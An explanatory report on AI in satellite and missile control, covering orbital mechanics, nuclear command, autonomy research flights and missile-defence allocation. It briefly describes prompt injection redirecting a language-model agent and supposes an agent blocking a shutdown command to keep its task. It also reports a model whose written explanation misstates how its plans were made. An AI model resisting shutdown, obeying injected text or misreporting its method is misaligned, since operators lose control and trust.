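# AI control of satellites and missiles, and the risk that a rogue actor seizes it

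## What is needed to control a satellite or a missile?

Armed forces depend on satellites to spot missile launches, relay orders, photograph the ground and tell ships and aircraft where they are. Software has always helped fly satellites, and armed forces are now giving it, including artificial intelligence, a larger role both in orbit and in missile defence. Some writers fear that a hostile state, a hacker, a small group, a company or an AI system will gain control of satellites or missiles and use them to attack or coerce.

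The fear of a rogue takeover combines three claims: that armed forces are giving AI real control over satellites and weapons, that someone without authority could seize that control, and that doing so would give them real power. Each can be true while the others are false. A hacker might seize a satellite that has no AI on board, and an AI system might fly a satellite with too little fuel to threaten anything. Control also means different things for satellites and missiles. Operators command a satellite throughout its life, but nobody steers an ordinary ballistic missile after its first few minutes of flight.

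### How operators fly a satellite

The textbook *Satellite Communications* divides a satellite into a payload, such as a camera or radio relay, and a bus, which carries the payload and supplies its power, heating, propulsion and radio. The antennas, control centres and networks on Earth that operate the satellite are usually called the ground segment. Staff in the control centre receive telemetry, a stream of readings on the craft's voltages, temperatures and position, and send commands over the command link, a radio channel that military satellites normally encrypt. The satellite's receiver checks the form of each message and, on a well-protected craft, its cryptographic credentials, and the onboard computer then carries out the command. Nothing on board identifies the person who sent it, so in practice anyone who can send commands that pass these checks controls the satellite.

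A satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km high) circles the planet in one and a half to two hours (Reesman and Wilson, 2020) and is in view of any one ground station for only some minutes at a time. A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km up, stays above one point on the equator and so never leaves its station's view. Operators of low satellites load lists of timed commands in advance. According to the university textbook *Space Systems Engineering*, a spacecraft usually cannot rely on continuous real-time control, so it has to sense its own condition and respond safely to surprises. Satellites have therefore always had some autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human approving each one, and this does not require AI.

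From minute to minute, a satellite mostly controls the direction it faces, which engineers call its attitude. A star camera or gyroscope measures the attitude, and the computer compares it with the one operators requested. To correct any difference, electric motors speed up or slow down small flywheels inside the satellite. As a wheel spins up one way, the satellite turns the other way. The wheels run on electricity from the solar panels, so pointing uses almost no propellant.

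A satellite needs thrusters to move to a different orbit, and they use fuel that normally can't be replaced. An intruder with command of a satellite could turn its antennas away from Earth within minutes, but could move it only as far as its remaining fuel allows.

### Why orbits are hard to change

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth curves away beneath it as it falls. In a circular orbit, its speed depends only on its distance *r* from the Earth's centre: v = √(GM/r), where GM, the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass, is 3.99 × 10¹⁴ m³/s². At an altitude of 500 km, *r* is 6,870 km and the speed is about 7,620 metres per second, roughly ten times that of a bullet. Firing its engine forwards or backwards moves a satellite onto a different orbit, rather than making it go round the same circle faster or slower.

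Engineers use delta-v, the total change of speed that a spacecraft's fuel can give it, to measure how demanding such changes are. Reesman and Wilson compare delta-v to a fuel gauge. *Maneuvering in Space*, a 2005 chapter by the physicists David Wright, Laura Grego and Lisbeth Gronlund, gives the two formulas that matter most here.

The first gives the price of climbing. The satellite fires once to stretch its circle into an ellipse whose highest point touches the new altitude, coasts half an orbit, and fires again to round the ellipse off. For a small climb between circular orbits of radius r₁ and r₂, with speeds v₁ and v₂, the two burns together cost

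Δv ≈ (r₂ − r₁)/(r₂ + r₁) × (v₁ + v₂)/2

From 500 to 600 km, the fraction is 100/13,840, or 0.0072, and the average speed is about 7,590 m/s. The product is 55 m/s.

The second formula covers tilting the plane of the orbit by an angle θ without changing its height:

Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

Tilting the orbit by 10 degrees at 500 km takes a velocity change of 2 × 7,620 × 0.0872, or about 1,330 m/s, some 24 times as much as the climb. The satellite is moving so fast that even a modest change of direction requires a large sideways change in velocity. The table compares these two results with other figures from *Maneuvering in Space*.

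| Manoeuvre | Delta-v |
| :--- | ---: |
| Raise a circular orbit from 500 to 600 km | 55 m/s |
| Raise a circular orbit from 400 to 1,000 km | 320 m/s |
| Tilt a 500 km orbit by 10 degrees | 1,330 m/s |
| Tilt a 500 km orbit by 30 degrees | 3,900 m/s |
| Climb from 400 km to geostationary altitude | 3,900 m/s |

Few satellites carry enough propellant for the manoeuvres in the table's lower rows. Reesman and Wilson put the total velocity change available to a shoebox-sized satellite at 100 m/s or less. That would raise its orbit by under 200 km or tilt it by about three quarters of a degree. Larger satellites can do more, but with conventional propellant a satellite needs its own mass in fuel to change its velocity by 2,000 m/s. In 2018 a rocket left one geostationary satellite in an orbital plane 17 degrees off, and the satellite used about 40 per cent of the velocity change available over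 its lifetime to correct the error.

Satellites can change orbit using less propellant, but most of the ways to do so are slow. Ion thrusters get more delta-v from each kilogram of propellant but push so gently that a manoeuvre can take months. Tilting an orbit takes less delta-v at high altitude, where satellites move more slowly. At geostationary height it takes about 40 per cent of the delta-v needed at 500 km. The bulge at the Earth's equator also gradually swings orbital planes around the planet's axis, at a rate that depends on altitude, so an operator who can wait can get some of that rotation with almost no propellant. Leaders of US Space Command want military satellites to manoeuvre far more often than they do now. The Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024), the Aerospace Corporation's policy arm, questioned whether this is feasible within the limits of orbital physics.

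Reaching another satellite also requires matching its position, because two craft can share an orbit and still be on opposite sides of the Earth. A satellite catches up or falls back by moving temporarily to an orbit with a different period. In an example from *Maneuvering in Space*, a craft at 400 km changes its speed by 100 m/s to leave its orbit, drifts for about 20 hours to shift its position by half an orbit, and changes its speed by another 100 m/s to return. Proximity operations, in which one spacecraft deliberately manoeuvres close to another, require matching altitude, plane and position at the same time, and Reesman and Wilson expect that moving an attacking satellite into place could take weeks. A stolen satellite could therefore pull alongside only those craft whose orbits already resemble its own. Crossing another craft's path at high speed can take less fuel but requires very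 exact timing.

### Who launches a missile

A cruise missile flies inside the atmosphere on a jet engine, like an aircraft. A ballistic missile burns its rocket engines for a few minutes and then coasts, and its speed and direction when the engines stop determine where it lands. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases.

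In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile's engines burn and give off a bright plume that satellites can detect. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space with discarded rocket parts and any decoys. This phase lasts about 20 to 30 minutes on a path from North Korea to the continental United States, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the warhead's speed as around 24,000 km/h. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and lasts less than a minute. The full flight from North Korea to Boston, some 11,000 km, takes about 40 minutes. A defender can try to hit the missile in any phase. The planned American system called Golden Dome would keep some interceptors in orbit to reach missiles while they are still boosting.

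An outsider has very little opportunity to take control of a long-range ballistic missile after launch. Modern ones steer by their own gyroscopes and accelerometers during the boost phase and take no radio orders in flight. Some newer warheads can manoeuvre, but under their own guidance. Controlling a ballistic missile therefore means controlling the decision to fire it, or the crew and equipment that carry out that decision. Certain cruise missiles can be redirected in flight, such as recent versions of the American Tomahawk, which can accept a new target over a satellite link.

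In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on nuclear command describes the steps. If radars and satellites report an attack, the president holds an emergency conference with military advisers and may have less than ten minutes to decide. The president chooses from a book of prepared plans carried by a military aide, confirms their identity to the Pentagon with codes from a personal card, and gives the order, which Strategic Command carries out. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although doubts about its legality would probably lead to consultation. According to Bruce Blair, a command-and-control expert cited in the primer, land-based missiles then fire in about two minutes and submarines in about fifteen, and the order cannot be reversed.

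The leaders of France and North Korea can also order a nuclear strike alone, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have access to the codes, but outsiders do not know whether all three must agree. Pakistan requires consensus in a council, according to the group's report *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, and little is public about China's procedure. Control of conventional missiles and defensive interceptors is looser everywhere. Governments delegate the decision to fire to commanders of ships, batteries and air-defence sectors, under rules of engagement set beforehand, and software has the most room to take over these decisions.

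Some satellites are part of nuclear command and control (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which nuclear forces are warned, ordered and restrained. The American NC3 has perhaps 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject. Infrared satellites detect launches, and hardened communications satellites carry some of the orders from leaders to the forces. Someone who took over one of these satellites would be more likely to corrupt or cut off the information a president receives than to gain the ability to launch a missile. The American system guards against false warnings by drawing on two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites.

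### Three kinds of control software

When a company or an air force announces that "AI" will fly something, it may mean any of three quite different things.

Classical control uses rules that engineers write down. For pointing a satellite, the simplest useful rule sets the turning force as −k₁ × (pointing error) − k₂ × (rate of turn). The first term pushes the satellite back towards the right direction, and the second keeps it from swinging past. Engineers choose the two constants, and with a decent model of the satellite they can prove that it will settle in the right direction. Nearly all satellites and missiles are controlled by refined versions of such rules, which few specialists would call AI.

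A learned controller replaces the written rule with a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers build a simulator and a score that, for instance, rewards gentle docking and penalises wasted fuel. A training program then adjusts the numbers over many simulated flights until the network's commands score well. This method, called reinforcement learning, can find good solutions where nobody knows how to write a rule. However, engineers can seldom prove much about the resulting network, so they test it, and it may still behave strangely in situations that the simulator left out. The network can only turn positions and speeds into thruster firings.

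A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools. The model receives a goal and a description of the current state as text, then writes the next step, such as a command or a short program. Other software executes that step and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. Such an agent can read manuals, write code and handle problems nobody anticipated. It is too slow for the split-second corrections of attitude control, so on a spacecraft it would more naturally set targets for a classical controller.

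It also brings two risks that the older kinds largely lack. Its instructions and its data both arrive as text, so an outsider who can insert text into the data may be able to redirect it. Unlike a controller that only sets wheel speeds, it can also plan over many steps, which is why people mainly have this kind of software in mind when they worry about an AI system working against its operators.

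### Where the human stands

Whichever kind of software they use, designers must also decide what it may do without human approval. Suppose a program detects debris heading for a satellite and calculates an engine burn to avoid it. With a human in the loop, the burn happens only if an operator approves it. With a human on the loop, the burn happens at a set time unless the operator cancels it. With the human out of the loop, the satellite carries out the burn and reports it afterwards, so nobody can intervene.

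The terms apply to single functions, so one satellite can combine all three. Nobody approves each change of wheel speed, even on a satellite whose orbit changes need two signatures. A person who has a few seconds to decide and sees only the program's recommendation is formally in the loop, but may exercise little judgement.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American policy that the Congressional Research Service quotes, promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch to the information the president relies on. *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector* (Ayala Arboleda, 2026) mentions a report that a private company is developing AI tools to combine data from American early-warning satellites.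 A president could keep sole authority over the launch while such a program influenced the information behind the decision.

### Four kinds of rogue actor

In this report, a rogue actor is anyone who controls a satellite or weapon system without lawful authority. The first kind is a state that breaks the rules, such as a government that puts a nuclear weapon in orbit, which the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids. Ayala Arboleda repeats a rumour that Russia has already done this, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the US government is concerned that Russia is developing the capability.

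The second kind is a hacker or an armed group, such as a criminal gang that breaks into a satellite operator's control centre and sends commands from it.

The third group, insiders and companies, is harder to classify. Elon Musk, who controls the rocket company SpaceX, reportedly decided more than once to cut off the Ukrainian military's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Ayala Arboleda writes that Musk consulted neither the American nor the Ukrainian military. But SpaceX owned the satellites, so switching off the service was not theft. The case shows how much one private person can affect a war, but it would fully fit the definition only if a contract or a law had denied Musk that choice.

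The fourth kind is an AI system that acts against its operators. In a hypothetical example, an agent assigned to keep a satellite in service blocks a shutdown command from the control centre because a shutdown would end its task.

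## What have AI systems done at the controls of spacecraft?

In published research flights, AI has done little at the controls. A small neural network turned a 4.2 kg satellite for minutes at a time, and a language model adjusted one setting of a program that kept a computer cool. Software that follows written rules has done far more. It has docked satellites without a pilot, and it now steers satellites away from possible collisions more than a thousand times a day. All the results in which language models chase other spacecraft or plan orbit changes come from simulators.

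### Autonomy before machine learning

Twenty years ago, spacecraft could already approach each other without a pilot. In April 2005 the US Air Force launched XSS-11, a small experimental satellite that closed in on the spent upper stage of its own rocket and circled it more than 75 times.

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) in the same month. The craft was to fly its whole mission from a stored program and could not receive orders from the ground. It was supposed to approach an old communications satellite, hold at set distances and leave. Instead it burned fuel much faster than planned and, about eleven hours into the flight, hit the satellite at roughly 1.5 m/s. NASA's investigators traced the accident to the computer repeatedly restarting its estimate of the craft's position and speed from faulty readings. DART's collision-avoidance software relied on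 the same wrong estimate.

In Orbital Express, a 2007 mission of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a servicing craft separated from a client satellite, returned, caught it, pumped fuel into it and swapped a battery. Ground controllers approved many of the steps at first, then dropped these approvals one by one as confidence grew. When a computer fault aborted one approach, engineers on the ground needed several days to bring the two craft back together.

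### Dodging collisions by the thousand

The busiest autonomous system in orbit is probably Starlink's collision-avoidance system. Operators publish predictions of where their satellites will be, with estimates of the uncertainty, and a US Space Force squadron compares the predictions every eight hours. Software calculates the probability of a collision for each close pass, and if it is above a set threshold, the satellite fires its thrusters without needing human approval. This threshold check is ordinary software, although press reports often call it AI. SpaceX may use learned components elsewhere in the system.

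SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that licenses its satellites, that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total of 207,152 averages one manoeuvre every 76 seconds across a fleet of nearly 10,000.

The news article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* reports 148,696 manoeuvres in the previous half-year, and more than three times as many over the whole year as in 2024. This doesn't show that orbit has become three times as dangerous, because SpaceX had lowered the collision risk at which it moves a satellite, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, an article on an earlier filing. SpaceX now moves a satellite when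 the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000, so most of these manoeuvres are precautions. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had avoided exactly the threshold risk, skipping them all would have led to an expected 0.06 collisions, although some passes were certainly riskier than that.

A harder problem arises when both satellites can move, because each may dodge into the other's new path. In late March 2021 OneWeb, a rival internet company, launched a batch of satellites that had to climb through the Starlink layer at about 550 km to reach their orbit at 1,200 km. The US military warned that one of them would pass close to a Starlink satellite on 3 April. OneWeb told reporters that the warning put the chance of collision at 1.3 per cent and the miss distance at about 58 metres. According to OneWeb, SpaceX could only offer to switch off its satellite's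 automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could move its own satellite. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss. It said that the two companies had cooperated, that the probability had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, and that the satellites would have passed safely even if neither had moved. In both accounts, people at the two companies decided which satellite would move.

SpaceX has since made that kind of settlement a standing arrangement. When another operator's satellite crosses a Starlink layer, that operator is responsible for any manoeuvre while the pass is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the pass gets near. The two sides agree on this once and need not discuss every pass. SpaceX still coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the half-year. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times.

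The system depends on accurate predictions, many of which come from outside SpaceX. SpaceX complains that some predictions show satellites in stable circular orbits hitting the ground, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often are Chinese spacecraft. One of them, Yaogan-36 04C, caused 1,057 manoeuvres and belongs to a series that Western analysts regard as military reconnaissance satellites.

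### A neural network turns a satellite

On 30 October 2025, a controller trained by machine learning took over the pointing of InnoCube, a satellite the size of three stacked 10 cm cubes built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project aimed to do something similar on a European Space Agency satellite, but its full AI control never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

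Once a second, the network received 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rate of turn, the wheel speeds and its own last command. It returned three torques, one for each of the satellite's flywheels. The team trained the network entirely in a simulator. They varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and added sensor noise and small changes of orbit, so that the network would not depend on an exact model of the satellite.

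In the first test, the satellite came within one degree of the requested direction on all three axes after 114 seconds and stayed there for another 276 seconds. In December, a retrained version made seven large turns in one session and settled in 44 to 96 seconds each time. The hardware had faults that the simulator did not include. Wheels failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after switching on, and their speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The satellite settled despite these faults, which is the strongest evidence in the study that training in simulation can carry over to orbit.

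The accuracy figures deserve more caution because InnoCube has no star camera, so the team measured pointing errors with the same gyroscope that fed the network. The figures show that the network removed the error it could measure, but they do not show how far the satellite's true direction drifted. The team also flew InnoCube's ordinary controller on the same turns, but only as a reference, since nobody had tuned it for high performance.

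Humans controlled nearly everything except the turning. They chose the target direction, started each session and limited it to 15 minutes. A separate program, which the team calls a Safety Cage, compared the satellite's readings with fixed limits, such as a rotation of 20 degrees per second. If a reading passed its limit, the program switched the controller off and left the satellite idle until an operator reset it. Idling does InnoCube little harm because it has solar panels on every long side and charges even while tumbling. It would do more harm to a large satellite that must keep an antenna pointed at Earth. The network had no thrusters to command, so no mistake it made could have changed the orbit.

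NASA's Starling mission tested autonomy in a group of four small satellites, launched in July 2023. The satellites exchanged data by radio and divided up a measuring task, each choosing which navigation signals to record as the signals passed through the upper atmosphere. Starling also tested software for planning orbital manoeuvres on board. Its programs used explicit rules, not neural networks, to search for good plans. Ground teams set the goals. After the main mission ended in May 2024, NASA and SpaceX used the swarm to test automatic coordination with Starlink, so that software could decide which satellite should move.

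### A language model on the Space Station

In September 2025 a language model helped run equipment on the outside of the International Space Station. Mousist believes this was the first such system in a real flight environment (*ASTREA*, 2025). An earlier model on the station, Space Llama, only helped astronauts find information.

The experiment used a fanless computer with 16 processor cores. Fifteen cores ran an artificial heavy load, and the control software ran alone on the sixteenth. A learned controller adjusted the speed of the fifteen cores and switched them on and off to get as much computing as possible without any sensor passing 57 °C. A language model, a small version of Qwen2.5 with about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, supervised this controller from a distance. It could change only one setting, which governs how often the controller tries something other than its current best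 guess. For each decision, the model received a short summary of recent performance and chose from a fixed menu of options, such as exploring more or leaving the setting alone.

On the ground, the computer overheated 42 per cent less often over 24 hours with this arrangement than with the learned controller alone. In orbit, with a summary every 15 minutes, the arrangement did worse. The station passes from sunlight into shadow and back every 90 minutes, and the model took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer. Advice based on the sunlit half of an orbit could therefore arrive in the dark half, when it no longer applied. Mousist then lengthened the summary period to 90 minutes, a full orbit. The model was no faster, but its advice was now based on a whole cycle of heating and cooling, which the next orbit would resemble.

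| Average over 24 hours in orbit | Controller alone | Model, 15-minute summaries | Model, 90-minute summaries |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Overheating events | 66 ± 24 | 82 ± 33 | 22 ± 9 |
| Control steps before overheating | 450 ± 296 | 364 ± 190 | 1,555 ± 824 |
| Processor use | 40% ± 18 | 23% ± 3 | 48% ± 11 |

The figures after the ± signs give the spread between runs. On the first two measures, the harm from the 15-minute version lies within that spread, so it may be partly due to chance. The gain from the 90-minute version is too large to dismiss as chance, but a language model may not have been needed to produce it. Mousist's instructions to the model already specified which range to choose when the processor was moderately or heavily used. A few lines of ordinary code could have applied the same rules once per orbit, but the experiment did not test this.

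### Chasing a target in a video game

Language models have had far more freedom in simulators. The best-known test is a public competition in which software pilots one satellite against another in Kerbal Space Program, a commercial game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes an entry that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and came second to a method based on differential equations.

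The program turned the positions and velocities of both spacecraft into a text prompt, and the model replied with a thrust direction such as "forward, left, up". In the most closely studied scenario, the target fires its engine at full thrust when the pursuer comes near. A pursuer that does nothing passes the target at 225 m. Without help, GPT-3.5 did little better and often failed to produce a valid command. When the prompt included one worked example and a request to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 came within 22 m on average and always gave valid commands.

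After the competition the team trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on recorded flights by a simple rule-following bot.

| Pilot | Closest approach, best run | Closest approach, average | Speed at closest approach |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama 3, no extra training | 53 m | 141 m | 51 m/s |
| Llama 3, trained on 50 flights | 12 m | 30 m | 27 m/s |
| The bot that flew those flights | 34 m | 36 m | 17 m/s |
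| Human player | 6 m | 6 m | 4 m/s |

The trained model outdid its teacher only on distance, though Carrasco and colleagues stress that result. On the competition's full score, which also counts speed, fuel and time, the bot got 64 and the model 195, where lower is better. The model also passed its target at 27 m/s, which is closer to a near miss than to a rendezvous. Delay was part of the trouble. The model took about 3.5 seconds per answer on a workstation with five powerful graphics cards, and at 27 m/s a spacecraft covers more than 90 m in that time. The paper's delay figures for GPT-3.5 can't be used for comparison, because the column of best times exactly repeats the competition scores printed elsewhere in the paper.

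Both models are now old, and newer ones would very likely fly better, so the study's results are a lower bound on what language models can do in this game.

### Planning burns and stopping a tumble

A real manoeuvre needs exact thrust values, not just directions such as "forward" and "left". In *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters could supply these values. They used a conventional optimiser to compute 1,600 efficient transfers between two orbits and divided each into 500 steps. They then trained Llama 2 to read a position and velocity as text and write out the matching thrust.

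In 100 simulated transfers from random starting points, the language model always reached the target orbit. The optimiser failed in 17. It found no answer in four of those, and in the other 13 it took more than the single trip round the planet that the task allowed. However, the optimiser worked from a crude first guess, and a mission team would try again with a better one. When the optimiser succeeded, it was also far more precise than the model. In a harder set, with shifted starting points, the model missed once in 100 and its typical position error was about 0.2 per cent of the final orbit's radius, which would be around 80 km for a transfer to geostationary orbit.

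The same team taught one model both orbit transfer and landing, with almost no loss of performance on the transfers. The model did less well at landing. Near the ground, the thrust it commanded often exceeded the engine's limits, probably because few of the training examples covered disturbances that late in the descent.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, replaced some of the copying with practice. They first trained a model of 4 billion adjustable numbers on solved examples, then let it write several plans for the same starting state and ran each plan in a simulator. Training rewarded a plan according to how far it beat the average of its group:

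advantage = (score of this plan) − (average score of all plans for that state)

Training made plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. The method saves a lot of memory because it needs no second network to estimate how good a situation is.

In the orbit-raising test, the trained model raised a craft's orbit to between 1.7 and 1.9 times its starting radius. In the other spacecraft test, it had to stop a tumbling satellite, and Jain and Linares report that rotation fell to nearly zero within about three seconds. That time is hard to reconcile with the torques they report. Stopping the fastest spin about the axis with the largest moment of inertia takes 14 newton-metre-seconds of torque multiplied by time. The reported torques on that axis, mostly under 2 newton-metres, supply at most 6 in three seconds, and the interaction between the axes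 can make up only part of the rest.

The model also writes an explanation before each plan, which the two researchers present as a way for operators to check the plan. According to their sample explanation, the controller is using an optimal-control method. In fact, the model runs no such method and only writes numbers that resemble the results of one, so an operator who trusted the explanation would be wrong about how the plan was produced.

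### An AI that designs the pilot

A few months later, the same two researchers moved the language model off the spacecraft. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), Jain and Linares used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train a small neural network that would do the flying. Claude proposed a change to the network's training settings, ran the training, read the result and proposed the next change.

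They set two simulated tasks. In the first, a 500 kg craft had 800 seconds to reach a target up to about 110 m away. Over 57 experiments, the average miss fell from 16 m to 0.09 m. Training starts from random numbers, so a single good run can be luck. To check for this, they retrained the leading designs ten times from new random starting points. The better design missed by 0.10 m on average, compared with 4.04 m for the standard settings. A random search through 60 settings reached 0.64 m, but it did not try training runs as long as the agent's.

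In the second task, the craft started on the far side of a forbidden sphere 5 m in radius and had to go round it to a docking point just outside. None of the 24 random designs did this safely, while the agent's final design did so in all ten retrainings. Much of this success came from a conventional safety filter, a short calculation that corrects any thrust command that would take the craft into the sphere. Without the filter, even a well-trained network cut across the edge. Jain and Linares then undid the agent's changes one at a time and found that only more examples and longer training mattered much. An engineer might have tried both early on, so the agent's work saved labour and provided careful checking more than it produced new ideas.

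### The distance to military satellites

The US Air Force helped fund the Kerbal work and the fine-tuning study, and the competition's tasks clearly resemble military operations. Besides the chase, one task requires a craft to approach a satellite while avoiding its guard, and another requires it to take a position between a target and the Sun. Armed forces do not publish everything they fly, so more may be in orbit than the public record shows.

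Approaching another satellite does not require AI, as XSS-11 and Orbital Express showed. A learned pilot would mainly help against a target that dodges, but the simulations leave out the hardest part, which is estimating the target's motion. The game and the research simulators gave the software the positions and speeds it needed, while a real pursuer has to estimate them with its own cameras or radar. A bad navigation estimate wrecked DART. Computing power is a second obstacle. On the Space Station, one processor core took up to eight minutes to get an answer from a very small model. A larger model could run on the ground and send its orders over the command link, but it could reach a satellite in low orbit only during short passes over a ground station.

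Offline design avoids both the delay and the weak onboard computer, so AI may well reach military satellites that way first, with no language model on board. Operators would then depend on how well someone had checked the design. In the docking test, the agent could switch off the safety filter but left it on throughout. It could not edit the part of the program where Jain and Linares had put the rule that rejected any design entering the sphere.

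## What part does AI play in missiles and missile defence?

AI plays a small part in flying missiles but may soon play a large part in stopping them. Missile defence is the strongest practical case for handing military decisions to software, because it has to pick out real warheads and choose its shots within minutes or seconds. Satellites do not steer ballistic missiles, whose paths hardly change once their engines stop, so the popular picture of an AI in orbit steering missiles onto cities is wrong.

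### What satellites do for missiles

Satellites warn armed forces of enemy launches and provide the communications, navigation signals and targeting data that missiles need. Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, broadcast timed signals, and a cruise missile's receiver uses signals from several of them to work out its position. The signals contain no orders about where the missile should go. Reconnaissance satellites photograph places that planners may later decide to strike.

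The targeting link is getting faster. The US Space Force is building satellites that track aircraft from low orbit, and in May 2026 it gave SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract to field a working network by 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* (2026). The network is meant to send tracks to the armed services' fire-control units, the crews and computers that aim weapons. The first satellites will not cover the globe, and the Space Force wants them mainly for data to improve its processing and targeting software. Because a moving aircraft's position is out of date within seconds, software will have to handle most of the steps between sensor and weapon. Someone who corrupted the tracks could mislead a crew about where to shoot, but the crew, or a program acting for it, would still have to fire.

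### Software inside the missile

In guided missiles, AI can help with recognising targets, planning routes and coordinating several weapons.

Cruise missiles have compared camera images of the ground with stored pictures since the 1980s, using ordinary image matching. A neural network trained on many labelled pictures can recognise a type of object, such as a class of ship, even from angles that nobody photographed beforehand. This helps when jamming blocks navigation signals or when the target has moved. It also shifts part of the judgement about what to hit from a planner to a program, which may fail on anything missing from its training pictures.

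Route planning matters mostly for cruise missiles, which can fly around hills and air defences. A typical program divides the map into cells, scores each cell for danger and fuel use, and searches for the path with the lowest total. Planners can do this before launch with long-established methods that don't use machine learning. Machine learning would mainly help a missile replan quickly in flight.

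AI that coordinates several weapons is closer to research than to military use. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a language model that reassigns interceptors to targets during an engagement. Each interceptor gets exactly one target, each target ideally gets at least one interceptor, and any spare interceptors double up. The choice of targets and the steering depend on each other, because the targets an interceptor can reach depend on how it is already flying. The combined problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A language model can suggest a sensible reassignment but cannot guarantee the best one. Delays of several seconds, like those in the Kerbal tests, would also do more harm here, because missiles close on each other at several kilometres per second.

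In all three uses, a person can still decide whether to launch. This is harder in missile defence, because the attacker chooses when the defender's time to respond begins.

### From launch to intercept

A missile defence has to detect the launch, track the missile, tell the warhead from everything flying with it, assign interceptors and fire them.

Detecting and tracking a missile takes about a minute. The American Physical Society's study models a defence against two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for up to 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. Sensors detect the Hwasong-15 with confidence 45 seconds after launch, and computers need another 20 seconds to work out its course well enough to aim. If the defence gives up on protecting Alaska and the northern cities, its last chance to hit the missile comes at 285 seconds.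 The defence is ready to aim at the Hwasong-18 after 45 seconds and has to hit it by 165. An interceptor fired as early as possible therefore has 220 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 but only 120 to reach the Hwasong-18.

If the missile survives its boost phase, the hardest job is finding the warhead among the debris and decoys that coast with it. In space there is no air to slow the lighter objects, so a flimsy decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. A 2012 review by the US National Academies, which the American Physical Society quotes, concluded that no practical defence can avoid having to identify the warhead in space. Nuclear explosions at high altitude can also disrupt the radars and infrared sensors used to identify it.

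Machine learning might help tell warheads from decoys, because a neural network can find faint patterns in how an object spins, cools or reflects radar. But the network needs examples to learn from, and nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers have to train it on tests and on simulations of the decoys they can think of, while the attacker can design new ones after studying the defence.

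Identification fails in simpler conditions too. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and the base fired no interceptor, according to *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026).

### Which interceptor takes which missile

Once the defence has a list of threats, it has to share out its interceptors. Operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources, has a standard form for this, the weapon-target assignment problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) lists missile defence among its main applications. Let p_ij be the probability that interceptor i destroys missile j if the defence fires it at that missile. Let x_ij be 1 if the defence does so and 0 if it does not. Each interceptor can go to only one missile, and the defence tries to minimise

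expected missiles getting through = Σ_j Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

For each missile, the product is the chance that every interceptor sent at it misses, and the sum adds these chances over all the missiles. A planner who cares more about some missiles than others can multiply each term by a value.

Suppose the defence has three interceptors, each with a 60 per cent chance of a hit, and two missiles are coming. If it sends two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second, the first gets through with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the second with probability 0.4, so the expected number getting through is 0.56. If it sends all three at the first missile, that missile gets through with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, but the second certainly does, so the expected number is about 1.06. Even with the first allocation, which is much better, the defence stops both missiles only about half the time.

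There are eight ways to assign three interceptors to two missiles, since each interceptor has two choices. With N interceptors and M missiles there are M^N ways. Twenty interceptors and ten missiles give 10²⁰, and a computer that checked a billion assignments every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method solves every case quickly.

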